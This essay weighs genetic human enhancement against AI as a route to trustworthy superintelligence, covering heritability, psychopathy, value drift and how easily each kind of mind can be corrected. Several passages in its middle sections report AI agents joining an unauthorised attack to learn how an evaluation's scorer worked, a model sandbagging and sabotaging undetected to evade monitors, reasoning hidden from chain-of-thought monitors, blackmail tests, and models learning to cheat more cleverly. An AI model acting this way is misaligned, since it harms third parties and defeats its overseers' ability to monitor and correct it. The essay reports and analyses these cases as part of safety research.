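Some of the most reliable predictions about people are unwelcome, such as that most people put themselves and their families first and favour their own group over outsiders. Bostrom thinks that even an alien from an intelligent social species might show loyalty to its own group, resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. Rage is one of Panksepp and Biven's seven emotional systems, and Sarma and Hay note that it can bring feelings of triumph when it leads to victory.

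*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of what AI research could take from neuroscience, includes a proposal to work out the brain's reward functions and copy them selectively into AI systems, leaving out aggression and power-seeking. An enhanced embryo would inherit the bad motives along with the good, unless someone decided which ones to remove and found a way to do it.

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025), Roger Dearnaley argues that people can form alliances with an evolved mind but can't expect it to care only about them. Evolution doesn't produce creatures that serve unrelated creatures and ignore their own interests, because they would lose out to rivals that looked after themselves. A machine doesn't have this history, so its makers could in principle build one that wants nothing for itself, though Dearnaley expects this to be hard.

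If Dearnaley is right, inheriting human values makes both very good and very bad outcomes less likely. A person with ordinary human motives will probably be neither monstrous nor selfless, whereas a designed mind could be much worse than any human or much better. The case for preferring the human range is therefore strong for anyone who expects attempts at alignment to fail, and much weaker for anyone who expects them to succeed.

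Whether ordinary motives are good enough also depends on the plan. Under preparation, the researchers' self-interest would mostly help, because an AI that killed everyone would kill them and their children. But it could do harm if they had a chance to give the AI goals that favoured their own country or friends. Under augmentation, a mind that nobody could resist would have this same partiality. Laws and audits limit ordinary selfishness partly because people are roughly equal in ability, and it is unclear how well they would work on people far more capable than everyone else.

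### How much people vary

A prediction that holds for most people may fail for the person in a position to do great harm. Psychopathy is an extreme case, marked by a lack of remorse, shallow feelings and deceit, often with charm and an appearance of normality. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García et al., 2021) combined 15 studies of 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5% were psychopaths. The estimate fell to 1.2% when only studies using the standard instrument, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, were included. An interviewer scores a person on its 20 items, and the usual threshold is 30 out of 40.

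If a project chose 100 people at random, the chance of including at least one psychopath would be about 70% at the lower rate and 99% at the higher one. A real project would screen its staff, but it couldn't screen embryos by interview. Sanz-García and colleagues also found higher rates in samples from companies and other organisations than among students or in the wider community. Fearlessness and charm can help a career, so choosing people for their success might bring in more psychopaths than choosing at random. Psychopathy also seems to be a matter of degree, so some people below the threshold will have many of the same traits.

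Genes explain part of this variation. Researchers usually estimate how much by comparing identical twins, who share all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the DNA that varies between people. Doubling the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins gives a rough estimate of heritability, the share of variation between people associated with genetic differences.

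The heritability of antisocial behaviour in young people is about 50%, according to the *Annual Research Review* of early conduct problems (2025), and higher when the child is also callous and unemotional. Viding and colleagues put the heritability of callous and unemotional traits at 67% among seven-year-olds, a result cited in *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins*. A meta-analysis of 51 twin and adoption studies attributed less of the variance in antisocial behaviour, 32%, to additive genetic effects, according to *Genome-wide association data suggest ABCB1 and immune-related gene sets may be involved*. *An examination of early socioeconomic status and neighborhood disadvantage*, an adoption study, attributes about 20% to the shared family environment, which is more than for other behavioural traits.

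Estimates of the heritability of kindness vary with how it is measured. Hur and Rushton (2007), in *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour*, had mothers rate 514 pairs of South Korean twins aged two to nine and found a heritability of 55%. Other studies based on parents' reports gave 60 to 69% at age seven, according to *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood*, but an experiment with children of about that age found no significant genetic influence on their behaviour. *AVPR1A Variant Associated with Preschoolers' Lower Altruistic Behavior* reports a heritability of 31% for adults' donations to charity. *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms* describes work by Cesarini and colleagues, who tested how far twins trusted a partner in a game and found a heritability of 10% in the United States and 20% in Sweden.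 Some of the difference may arise because parents see a child in many situations, while an experiment tests behaviour in only one.

Scientists can't yet predict much about a person's values from DNA. In *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy*, a study of 46,861 customers of the testing company 23andMe, common variants explained 11% of the variance in answers to an empathy questionnaire, and no single variant passed the test for significance. *Exploring the genetic correlations of antisocial behaviour and life history traits* reports that DNA-based estimates of the heritability of antisocial behaviour range from 2.9% to 35%, depending on the method.

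These results are compatible with a shared human design, because heritability concerns only the differences between people. Genes build legs, but the number of legs a person has is barely heritable, because most people with fewer than two lost one to accident or illness. Similarly, everyone might have the brain systems for sympathy, but with a good deal of variation in their strength. But if a project makes a thousand enhanced children, each will have a different character, and the average will be much easier to predict than the exceptions.

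### Contraception and the target of evolution

People who doubt that training will give a machine the right goals often compare training to evolution. Natural selection, in a loose sense, targeted reproduction, yet it produced people who want sex and companionship, and who use contraception when they don't want children. Developers who reward a network for good behaviour may similarly get a network with some other goal.

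The contraception example is a warning to anyone who plans to create new motives by selecting for results, because the motives may not match what the selection was for. Enhancement mostly avoids this problem by starting with motives that already exist. People can want to preserve those motives even if they differ from what evolution selected for, just as a couple can use contraception without failing at anything they care about.

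Contraception raises doubt about whether human motives will have the same effects in new conditions. The desire for sex reliably led to children until people found a way to separate the two. Compassion and a sense of fairness may likewise lead to results we approve of only in the conditions people have known so far, and enhanced people could create very different conditions.

Someone who understood the desires of prehistoric people could have made a decent guess about contraception. If people enjoy sex and find children hard work to raise, many of them will separate the two when they can. Someone who knew only that natural selection favours reproduction would have guessed wrong. AI developers are closer to this second position, because they know which behaviour they rewarded but have much less idea what goals the network acquired. We know what other humans desire, partly because we have the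 same desires, so in this respect the contraception example supports the case for inheritance.

The warning does apply to genetic selection in the laboratory. Many rounds of selection on a polygenic score would be a new process with a new target, and could change people's characters in ways nobody planned.

### Whether the values worth keeping are inherited at all

The argument so far has assumed that the values we would want enhanced people to keep are genetic. Some critics of enhancement think most of them are cultural. In their view, many of our selfish wants, such as status and pleasure, come from innate drives, and morality often works against these drives. Societies need cooperation to last, so they develop norms of honesty and fairness and pass them on, largely through language. Language models learn from the same language and can already explain moral views in detail and apply them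 to somewhat unfamiliar cases, so the critics see no reason to think only a biological human could acquire human values.

There is considerable historical evidence that inherited motives do not determine people's values. Human genes have changed very little in 500 years, while common opinions about slavery, religious persecution and the rights of women have changed enormously. An enhancement programme in 1500 could have preserved every inherited motive and still produced brilliant people with values that would horrify us.

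Twin studies normally compare people within one society, so they can't detect the effect of a lesson that everyone in that society learns. If every child in a country learns that slavery is wrong, the lesson creates no differences between families. The critics can therefore accept the twin-study finding that, for many traits, the family home explains little of the difference between people.

The critics may therefore be right about where moral rules come from, but a machine that has learned those rules might not want to obey them.

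### Knowing values and caring about them

Psychopathy provides some evidence that people can learn a culture's values without coming to hold them. People with psychopathic traits grow up among the same moral rules as everyone else, and their outward normality suggests that many of them know the rules well, yet they feel little remorse when they break them. Some have very successful careers, so a mind can evidently be capable without these feelings. Exposure to a culture's values seems not to be enough to instil them unless the learner also has certain drives, and twin studies suggest that those drives depend partly on genes.

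Bostrom draws on David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could have true beliefs about what humans consider good and no desire to bring it about. Bostrom adds that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view, because even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire for something else could override them.

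Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that works like a brain, has tried to identify the drives that a machine would lack. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he describes the brain as a system that learns from built-in rewards, so that pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. He thinks some of these rewards are social, including one connected with other people's approval. Others come from a circuit for compassion and spite, which he places around a few small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, though the cells' role is a hypothesis. If something like this hypothesis is true, children take on the norms around them partly because approval matters to them, while a machine without such rewards could learn the same norms without wanting to follow them. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* that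 the human feeling of curiosity comes from particular machinery in the brain that an AI need not have.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes expects an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be dangerous because it would lack social drives. An AI that can run a company for years or found a new science can't be choosing its actions at random, so he thinks it must either search for actions that lead to outcomes it wants or imitate what skilled people do. A system that searches will act ruthlessly unless something restrains it. If its goal is to make a person happy, one effective plan is to drug them. If it loses reward when someone catches it lying, it can lie more carefully. Evolution restrained humans by giving them social instincts, but Byrnes doesn't think anyone yet knows how to do the same for machines.

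He largely agrees with the critics about current language models. He thinks these models aren't ruthless by default because they get nearly all of their abilities by imitating humans, most of whom aren't ruthless either. But he doubts that imitation can take a machine far beyond human knowledge. He argues that developers would have to add much more search or adopt another kind of AI to reach superintelligence, and that either change would bring back the ruthlessness.

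In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation joined an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, the testing organisation METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

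The models behind these agents could presumably have explained why it is wrong to break into a stranger's computers. Their conduct fits Byrnes's account of search that uses whatever works. But the evaluations tested hacking, and an agent in a badly configured test may mistake a real target for part of the exercise. The incidents are therefore better evidence that developers can't reliably predict what their agents will do than evidence about the agents' ultimate goals. They also suggest that hundreds of agents running on the same model can go wrong together because they share its faults. Human variety reduces this risk, since a thousand enhanced people would be unlikely to share one person's worst trait.

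A reader of Byrnes's essay objected that companies now train language models with more and more reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results. A model that started by imitating people might learn to plan this way and keep roughly human goals. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world. Humans in a similar position went from the Stone Age to modern science without outside help. Byrnes thinks today's models couldn't do this, and that any system that could would have to keep judging new ideas by their results until little of the original imitation was left. The reader answered that humans also judge ideas by results, yet their social instincts still restrain them, so a good enough imitation of humans might include that restraint. The dispute depends largely on how such an experiment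 would turn out, and nobody has run anything like it.

If developers could give machines human social drives, inheritance would lose much of its advantage. Sarma and Hay use the term "anthropomorphic design" for deliberately building an AI that resembles us, which they distinguish from the mistake of assuming that any AI will. Byrnes is working on a version of that project. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines researchers who have built a brain-like AI that is still a ruthless sociopath, and tries to work out what reward function they should write for it. Parents don't have to solve this problem, because most children develop some concern for others even though nobody can yet explain in detail how the brain produces it.

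## Whether enhanced people could be checked and corrected

We might trust an agent because we have reason to think its motives are good, or because we could find and repair bad motives before they did much harm. The argument that enhanced people would inherit human values concerns only the first reason, not what anyone could do if some of them turned out badly.

Good motives and easy correction can partly make up for each other. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of enhanced people have dangerous aims and that overseers would catch and correct one in ten of them. About 0.9% of enhanced people would remain dangerous. Suppose also that a new AI has a 30% chance of having dangerous aims and that its developers would catch and correct nine in ten such cases. The remaining risk would be 3%, and the developers would have to catch and correct 97% of cases to reduce it to 0.9%. If the difference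 in motives were small enough, the AI would be the safer option.

Some critics of enhancement think machines are so much easier to correct than people that this should settle the choice between enhancement and AI, though nobody knows how large the difference is. They compare people with trained AI on six points: how well we understand the way the mind learns, how far we control its experience, and whether we can read its thoughts, pause and restore it, edit it directly, and make identical copies. Some of these differences come from how brains work, and others from the current limits of neuroscience. Several exist because people have rights, and better science would not remove those.

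### Knowing how a mind learns

Developers know an AI's learning algorithm because they wrote it. They also know which behaviour they rewarded and how each reward changed the numbers inside the network. Neuroscientists currently can't give a comparable account of a brain, or explain in detail how rewards shape what a person comes to care about.

A genetic project would also need to know how thousands of small differences in DNA affect character. Predicting what a neural network will learn from its data may be about as hard, but AI researchers can change the data and train again. Geneticists are not allowed to create babies just to see how a set of genes turns out, so they rely mostly on correlations among people who already exist. None of those people is known to be close to seven standard deviations above the mean in intelligence.

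Knowing the algorithm has helped developers less than one might hope. They can't yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before their release. Parents, by contrast, often predict their children's behaviour fairly well without knowing any neuroscience.

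### Reading thoughts

Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this text for misbehaviour can work far better than watching only what a model does. Nobody can read a person's reasoning this way. Brain scanners and electrodes have recovered rough images and words in a few settings, but nothing as complex as a plan to deceive someone. People also know when they are in a scanner, while a model may have no sign that anyone is reading its chain of thought.

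This advantage of AI shrank during 2026. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had already warned that monitoring chains of thought missed some misbehaviour and might be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* still reported that models had little control over what they wrote in them. OpenAI found this reassuring because such models can't easily keep a bad intention out of the text.

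Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its monitorability had decreased. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well an observer can judge, from a system's behaviour and any other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as its makers intended. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI asked for evasion, and Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions in OpenAI's evaluations overall. OpenAI still concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain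 of thought.

Testing outside the company supports this. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. A monitor that reads a model's working can't check steps the model doesn't write down, and one of AISI's tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

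Ordinary improvements to models can make their written reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better initial training and some architecture changes help models reason without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but it expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring models as they grow more intelligent.

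Companies also make choices that affect how much of an AI's reasoning people can read. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, networks that pass information through the same layers more than once. They worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

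Researchers have meanwhile become better at looking inside the network. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a method called the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers estimate which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to say that word later. They average over a thousand texts so that the pattern reflects a general readiness to use the word rather than its role in one sentence. They can then see which words' patterns are active while the model works, including words it never writes.

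Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where the model, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail, but its internal patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. A candidate for a sensitive job also knows that someone is assessing him, but an interviewer cannot switch off that knowledge to see how he would otherwise behave.

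The lens reads only patterns that make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper behind the work, does not claim that all harmful reasoning passes through these patterns, and it allows that well-practised bad behaviour might bypass them.

Nobody has an equivalent method for people, mainly because of the limits of present science. But even if neuroscientists invented one, an enhanced person could refuse it. A law that forced some citizens to have their thoughts read because of genes that other people chose for them would be hard to justify.

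### Upbringing, restarts and repairs

Developers choose what a model learns from. The initial training uses so much text that they don't know everything in it, but for later training they increasingly write the examples and build the simulated environments themselves. Nobody controls a child's experience to this extent. A government could get closer by raising children in a closed institution, but the main obstacle is that this would seriously violate the children's rights. It also might not work, because children who recognise a lesson as propaganda can learn to repeat it without believing it, and some end up believing the opposite.

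Whether a mind can be paused and restored depends on how it is stored. A trained model is a file of numbers, which developers can stop, copy and replace with an earlier version. They can also start several copies from the same point and see which ones go wrong under different conditions. A brain stores what it has learned in its physical connections and keeps no earlier version to restore. Only something like whole brain emulation would remove this obstacle. An emulated person would also be a file, so only her rights would protect her from being paused or reset.

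Direct editing of AI already works in simple cases. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", its answer changed from 8 to 6. In a more practical experiment, they trained Claude to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when it wasn't interrupted, and removing the patterns this training had added undid most of the improvement.

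But developers who can change a model can't always repair it. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), companies that penalise cheating sometimes find that the model learns to cheat more cleverly, and none of the available remedies is reliable yet. Punishment can also teach people to hide what they do. Drugs and electrical stimulation can change a person's behaviour, but doctors can't yet use them to remove one bad intention and leave everything else alone. Even if they could, competent adults generally have the right to refuse treatment.

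### Copies and individuals

Copies of a model contain the same numbers, so developers can learn a good deal about all of them by testing one, although copies with different instructions may act differently. People's brains develop differently, so a project would have to assess every enhanced person separately, however good its tests became. It could reduce the variation by cloning one trusted adult, but the clones would have different experiences and their brains would still not develop in exactly the same way. A group of clones would also lose some of the protection that comes from people having different faults.

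### Twenty years for one result

A company can test an AI model, find a fault and retrain it within weeks or months. Anyone who changes an embryo's genes has to wait about 20 years to see what the adult is like. If one round of testing and retraining takes three months, a company can complete about 80 rounds in that time.

Each round can also include many more tests. OpenAI compared Astra with Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks taken from its own internal use, and Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. If a model did something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, independently each time, the chance that it would do so at least once in 54,000 tasks would be 1 − 0.9999<sup>54,000</sup>, or more than 99%. A person may get only a few chances in a lifetime to betray an important trust, so a person's clean record is much weaker evidence.

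That calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere and that the monitors notice when it misbehaves. Both assumptions are doubtful. OpenAI acknowledges that it can never test every situation that matters, and that more capable models can recognise an artificial test and behave differently, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026). Rapid development can also introduce new problems, since the changes that made Astra more capable may have made it harder to monitor.

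Geneticists could start a new cohort every year without waiting for the previous one to grow up, but they would be doing so before they knew how the earlier cohorts had turned out. With 1,000 births a year, there would be 20,000 enhanced people by the time the oldest turned 20. Some warning signs would appear earlier, such as callousness, which researchers already measure in seven-year-olds. But the project would have 7,000 children by the time the first cohort reached that age, and how people handle real power may not become clear until they are 40 or 50.

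This creates a difficulty for Yudkowsky and Soares, whose If Anyone Builds It supplement lists slow enhancement among the conditions for a trustworthy project. An adult might be able to take an enhancement in stages and stop if something went wrong. But an embryo's genes take effect over a whole childhood, so a germline project could go slowly only by making each cohort a little more intelligent than the last. If it raised intelligence by one standard deviation at a time and waited for each cohort to reach 20, it would need seven cohorts, or about 140 years, to reach Benson-Tilsen's target and see the result.

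The long wait also gives neuroscientists time to find better ways to understand and treat minds, and the birth of the first cohort would give everyone else 10 or 20 years' notice. But if scientists understood brains well enough to read and edit them, they might also be able to emulate one, or build an AI on the same principles. There may be only a short period, if any, in which people could reliably correct enhanced minds but could not yet build equally capable machines.

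### If a cohort turned out to be dangerous

Suppose a tenth of an enhanced cohort turned out to be brilliant sociopaths who were plotting to take power. If they were AI systems, their developers could shut them down or retrain them, and at present few people would object. For human beings, critics of enhancement mention execution, life imprisonment and some kind of forced re-education. These are appalling things to plan for people who never agreed to take part in the project.

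A court could imprison them for conspiring to overthrow a government if prosecutors could prove the plot. The authorities could also investigate people who seemed dangerous, but they couldn't fairly imprison someone for a bad result on a personality test, because lacking remorse is not a crime.

Errors in the test would make this worse. Suppose that 12 people in a cohort of 1,000 are psychopaths, the lower of the two rates in the previous section. A test that identified 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else would flag about 11 psychopaths and 49 other people, and would probably miss one psychopath. The 49 people wrongly flagged could lose their freedom, whereas a company that wrongly rejects a model loses time and money.

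The project could still correct its methods by stopping the procedure that led to the bad results and choosing different embryos next time. This would not affect the people already born, who could pass their genes on to children. Preventing them from having children would repeat the forced sterilisations of the twentieth-century eugenics movement.

These rights do not stop a project from limiting people's access to dangerous work. Nobody has a right to a job building superintelligence, so an employer could make audits and close supervision a condition of employment. Someone who refused would keep their freedom and intelligence but lose access to the laboratory. This is much weaker control than developers have over a model, and it works only if the person can't do comparable harm elsewhere.

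### What else would restrain enhanced people

Societies keep people in check without reading or editing their minds partly because one person can do only so much alone. Defenders of enhancement can reply that this would still be true of enhanced people. An AI that ran 50 times as fast as a human could do a year's thinking in about a week. Genetically enhanced people would still think at roughly human speed, so a conspiracy would take time and others would have more chances to notice it. They also couldn't copy themselves, so they would have to recruit accomplices, any of whom might go to the police.

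Enhanced people would depend on others for food, money and laboratories, and they could go to prison like anyone else. If they were only modestly more able than their supervisors, the supervisors could also follow most of their work. Yudkowsky and Soares's hope that a well-designed institution could prevent a seizure of power is plausible as long as its auditors understand what the researchers are doing.

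Radical enhancement would remove this last protection. Auditors can't find a deliberate flaw in work that is far beyond their understanding. Other enhanced people might find it, but then everyone else would have to trust them. The law would also restrain enhanced people less if they could break it without leaving evidence, or persuade legislators to change it. Their thinking speed and inability to copy themselves would still limit them, even at very high intelligence, unless the method was emulation. A digital person could run faster on better hardware and copy herself in minutes.

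Large numbers of enhanced people would cause different problems. Critics estimate very roughly that an enhanced child might cost $100,000, about the same as IVF with a surrogate mother today. A trillion dollars a year, the scale of spending on AI data centres, would then pay for ten million births annually. This would require working artificial wombs and laboratory-grown eggs. At that rate, 200 million enhanced people would be born before the oldest reached 20. They would not need to copy themselves to have a great deal of influence, and society might come to depend on them for research, business and government.

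A large number of enhanced people would probably disagree among themselves, which makes a single conspiracy less likely and gives them reason to watch one another. But ordinary people could lose most of their influence without any conspiracy, because the enhanced were better at nearly every important job. A small group of modestly enhanced researchers would leave most of the existing checks in place. Benson-Tilsen wants many people to have abilities beyond anyone's so far, so his plan would depend much more on their having good motives from the start.

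## Whether values survive enhancement

Starting with good motives is not enough if enhancement changes them. An adult who gets a brain implant might care about different things afterwards, and a brilliant child might grow up to reject the values their parents hoped to pass on. The case for relying on inherited values depends on neither happening to a dangerous extent.

### What counts as value drift

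Value drift is a change in what an agent cares about that the agent would have rejected beforehand. Many changes of mind are not value drift. Suppose a young surgeon moves to a poor country to save as many lives as she can. If she learns that clean water would save more lives than surgery and starts digging wells, her aim is the same. If she notices that she works harder for patients who remind her of her family and decides to treat everyone alike, she has changed her values by reflection, and her younger self would have agreed after hearing the reasons.

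If a drug company pays a doctor to prescribe its products, it has corrupted her, though she may still think bribery is wrong. Suppose instead that after ten years in a comfortable private practice, she no longer cares much about poor patients. Her values have drifted, because no fact or argument persuaded her and her younger self would have been appalled.

The obvious test for value drift is to ask what a person's earlier self would have said about her new values. Enhancement makes this test hard to use, because someone who becomes much cleverer may change her mind for reasons her earlier self could not have followed. The test doesn't work at all for an embryo, which has no values yet. Parents can only compare an enhanced child's values with their own, or with those they think the child would otherwise have had.

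Values can also drift without any change to the brain. A commenter on *Value drift threat models*, an essay about how an AI's goals might change, points out that a rapid and permanent change in surroundings is enough. People then have to apply their values to unfamiliar situations, and may do so in ways they would never have endorsed before. Unenhanced people's values will therefore drift too, so it would be unfair to expect enhanced people's values never to change.

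### Gandhi and the pills

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander uses a thought experiment to explore how far values could drift without anyone agreeing to the result. Gandhi refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer, because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee what he would do. He then accepts a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and the money could save lives.

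Gandhi then gets the same offer repeatedly. Alexander supposes that each version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming at most five percentage points less reluctant than he is now. The original Gandhi, at 100, plans to take five pills and stop at 95. But the Gandhi at 95 decides about the sixth pill, and he is content to go down to 90. The Gandhi at 90 is content to go down to 85. After 100 pills he has no reluctance left, although he never made a choice he disapproved of at the time.

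This happens because each pill changes the standard by which Gandhi judges the next one. If he kept his original standard, he would stop at 95. Weaker pills of a tenth of a percent would have the same result after 1,000 steps. Going slowly helps only if someone compares each new version with the original, not just with the previous one.

Alexander's solution is to set a limit in advance and make it binding. Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. At 95, Gandhi would like to move the limit to 90, but by then it is too late. Some readers prefer a stricter rule. Gandhi foresees that his later selves will reason as he does, so he treats the first pill as a decision to take them all. He would then refuse it and give up five million dollars he could have had with little risk.

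Someone who raised her intelligence in stages would be in a similar position, except that Gandhi knows what each pill does to his values, and she might not notice a change at all. Her changes might also go in random directions and partly cancel out. In that case, the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps, so 100 random steps of one point would leave Gandhi about ten points from where he began instead of 100, which is still twice his limit.

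A binding limit would also need a guardian whose values didn't change, and a much cleverer person might persuade the guardian not to enforce it. The problem gets worse if each enhanced generation designs the next. *Value drift threat models* describes a version of this in AI systems that build their own successors. Instrumental aims, such as gaining power or better tools, survive every handover, but concern for humans survives only if each generation takes care to pass it on, and each may understand it slightly differently.

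### Raising intelligence without changing preferences

One reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview objected that enhancement leaves the hardest part of alignment unsolved. Nobody knows how to make a mind far more intelligent while keeping its preferences fixed, and the reader saw no reason this would be easier in people than in machines.

The objection has some support from the other side of the debate. According to Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a core argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book about AI is that knowing a mind came from natural selection, or from training on data, does little to help us predict what it will want outside the conditions that produced it. If the argument is sound, it applies to radically enhanced people as well as to machines, because no human ancestor had an IQ of 205.

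Human preferences may also be fragile. The essay on drift argues that people's values depend closely on how they think, so making a person superintelligent without caring about her values would probably destroy many of them. An agent with an explicitly written goal would lose less. Loyalty, for example, may partly depend on not working out what each friend is worth, and someone who couldn't help calculating this instantly and accurately might find it harder to stay loyal.

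Defenders of enhancement reply that modest, slow enhancement doesn't require solving the general problem. An enhanced person would still have a childhood, bodily needs, and the brain structures that produce empathy. She would have one pair of hands and could attend to about one thing at a time. She could change her habits of thought but couldn't rewire her neurons at will. The people running an enhancement program could raise intelligence gradually, by adding a few genetic variants or implant connections at a time, whereas AI developers may not know which change will suddenly make a system much more capable.

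This is a reasonable answer for a gain of 10 or 20 IQ points, but it is less clear whether it holds for much larger gains. *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* calls a gain below one standard deviation weak, a gain of 1 to 2.5 medium, and anything larger strong, though it describes these cut-offs as arbitrary. For a child of average parents, Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations would be a gain almost three times the threshold for strong.

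His supporters can argue that seven standard deviations is still modest, because it is barely outside the existing human range. If 10,000 genetic variants affected intelligence equally, each person had a 50% chance of carrying each helpful one, and nothing else mattered, the average person would have 5,000 helpful variants, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 50. Someone seven standard deviations above the mean would have 5,350, only 50 more than someone at six standard deviations, which about one person in a billion reaches naturally.

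But geneticists don't know all the relevant variants. Suppose they know 1,200 of the 10,000, which in this simple model would explain 12% of the variance. All 350 extra variants would have to come from those 1,200, so the enhanced person would have 950 of them instead of the usual 600. The standard deviation for this smaller group is about 17, which puts her about 20 standard deviations above the mean. Her total across all 10,000 would be close to that of an ordinary genius, but no one who has ever lived has had so many of the known variants. If those variants also affect character, a total close to the human range offers little reassurance.

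An enhancement project would also face pressure to go beyond whatever limit seems safe. The FAQ argues that raising someone's IQ from 130 to 160 increases what they can contribute by much more than raising it from 100 to 130. If so, the people running the project would always have a good reason to take one more step, as Gandhi did.

### Intelligence and conduct in ordinary people

The best evidence on whether intelligence changes values comes from comparing people of different intelligence. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used a reasoning test to sort students into higher- and lower-scoring groups. Within each group, pairs played the prisoner's dilemma for money. In any one round, a player earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both cheat. After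 each round the same pair had a 75% chance of playing again, so a match lasted four rounds on average and a player who cheated could expect retaliation.

Groups with higher and lower scores began with similar rates of cooperation. Cooperation then became nearly complete in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the others. Differences in agreeableness had only a temporary effect. But when the researchers reduced the chance of another round to 50%, the gap in cooperation disappeared. The higher-scoring students seem to have been better at seeing when cooperation would benefit them. That is useful in a colleague, but it is not the same as caring about other people, and it does not protect them from someone who no longer needs them.

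Personality questionnaires show little connection between intelligence and kindness in either direction. *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim and colleagues, 2022) combined results from 162,636 people. Of the five broad traits psychologists usually measure, openness to experience (0.20) and neuroticism (−0.09) had the strongest correlations with intelligence, and agreeableness had a weaker correlation than either. *A meta-analytic review of the Dark Triad–intelligence connection* (O'Boyle and colleagues, 2013) looked for links between intelligence and narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism in 48 samples, and found no good support for the popular idea of the evil genius.

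These results are mildly encouraging for modest enhancement, but a correlation too small to notice in ordinary life could matter at the extremes. If the relationship is linear, a trait with a correlation of r should shift by 7r standard deviations when intelligence rises by seven standard deviations. If the correlation with compassion were −0.05, average compassion would fall by 0.35 standard deviations, and the share of people as callous as today's most callous 1% would rise to about 2.4%. With a correlation of +0.05, that share would fall to about 0.4%. Nobody knows whether the relationship stays linear that far out, and people whose high intelligence comes from laboratory selection may differ from people who have it naturally.

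### Damaged and stimulated brains

Brain injuries provide stronger evidence that values can change while intelligence stays the same. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (Anderson et al., 1999) describes two adults who had suffered damage to the front of the brain before they were 16 months old. Both grew up in stable homes and had broadly normal intelligence, but they stole, lied, showed little remorse, and reasoned about moral problems at a childish level. Two patients are too few for firm conclusions, but they show that a brain can lose much of its moral capacity and still perform about normally on intelligence tests. A project that checked only whether its methods raised IQ could miss this kind of harm.

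Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, is closer to deliberate enhancement. Leentjens and colleagues (2004) described a 62-year-old Dutch patient who became manic from the stimulation, behaved recklessly and ran up large debts. When his doctors switched the device off, his judgement returned, but his disease confined him to bed. They asked him what he wanted while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

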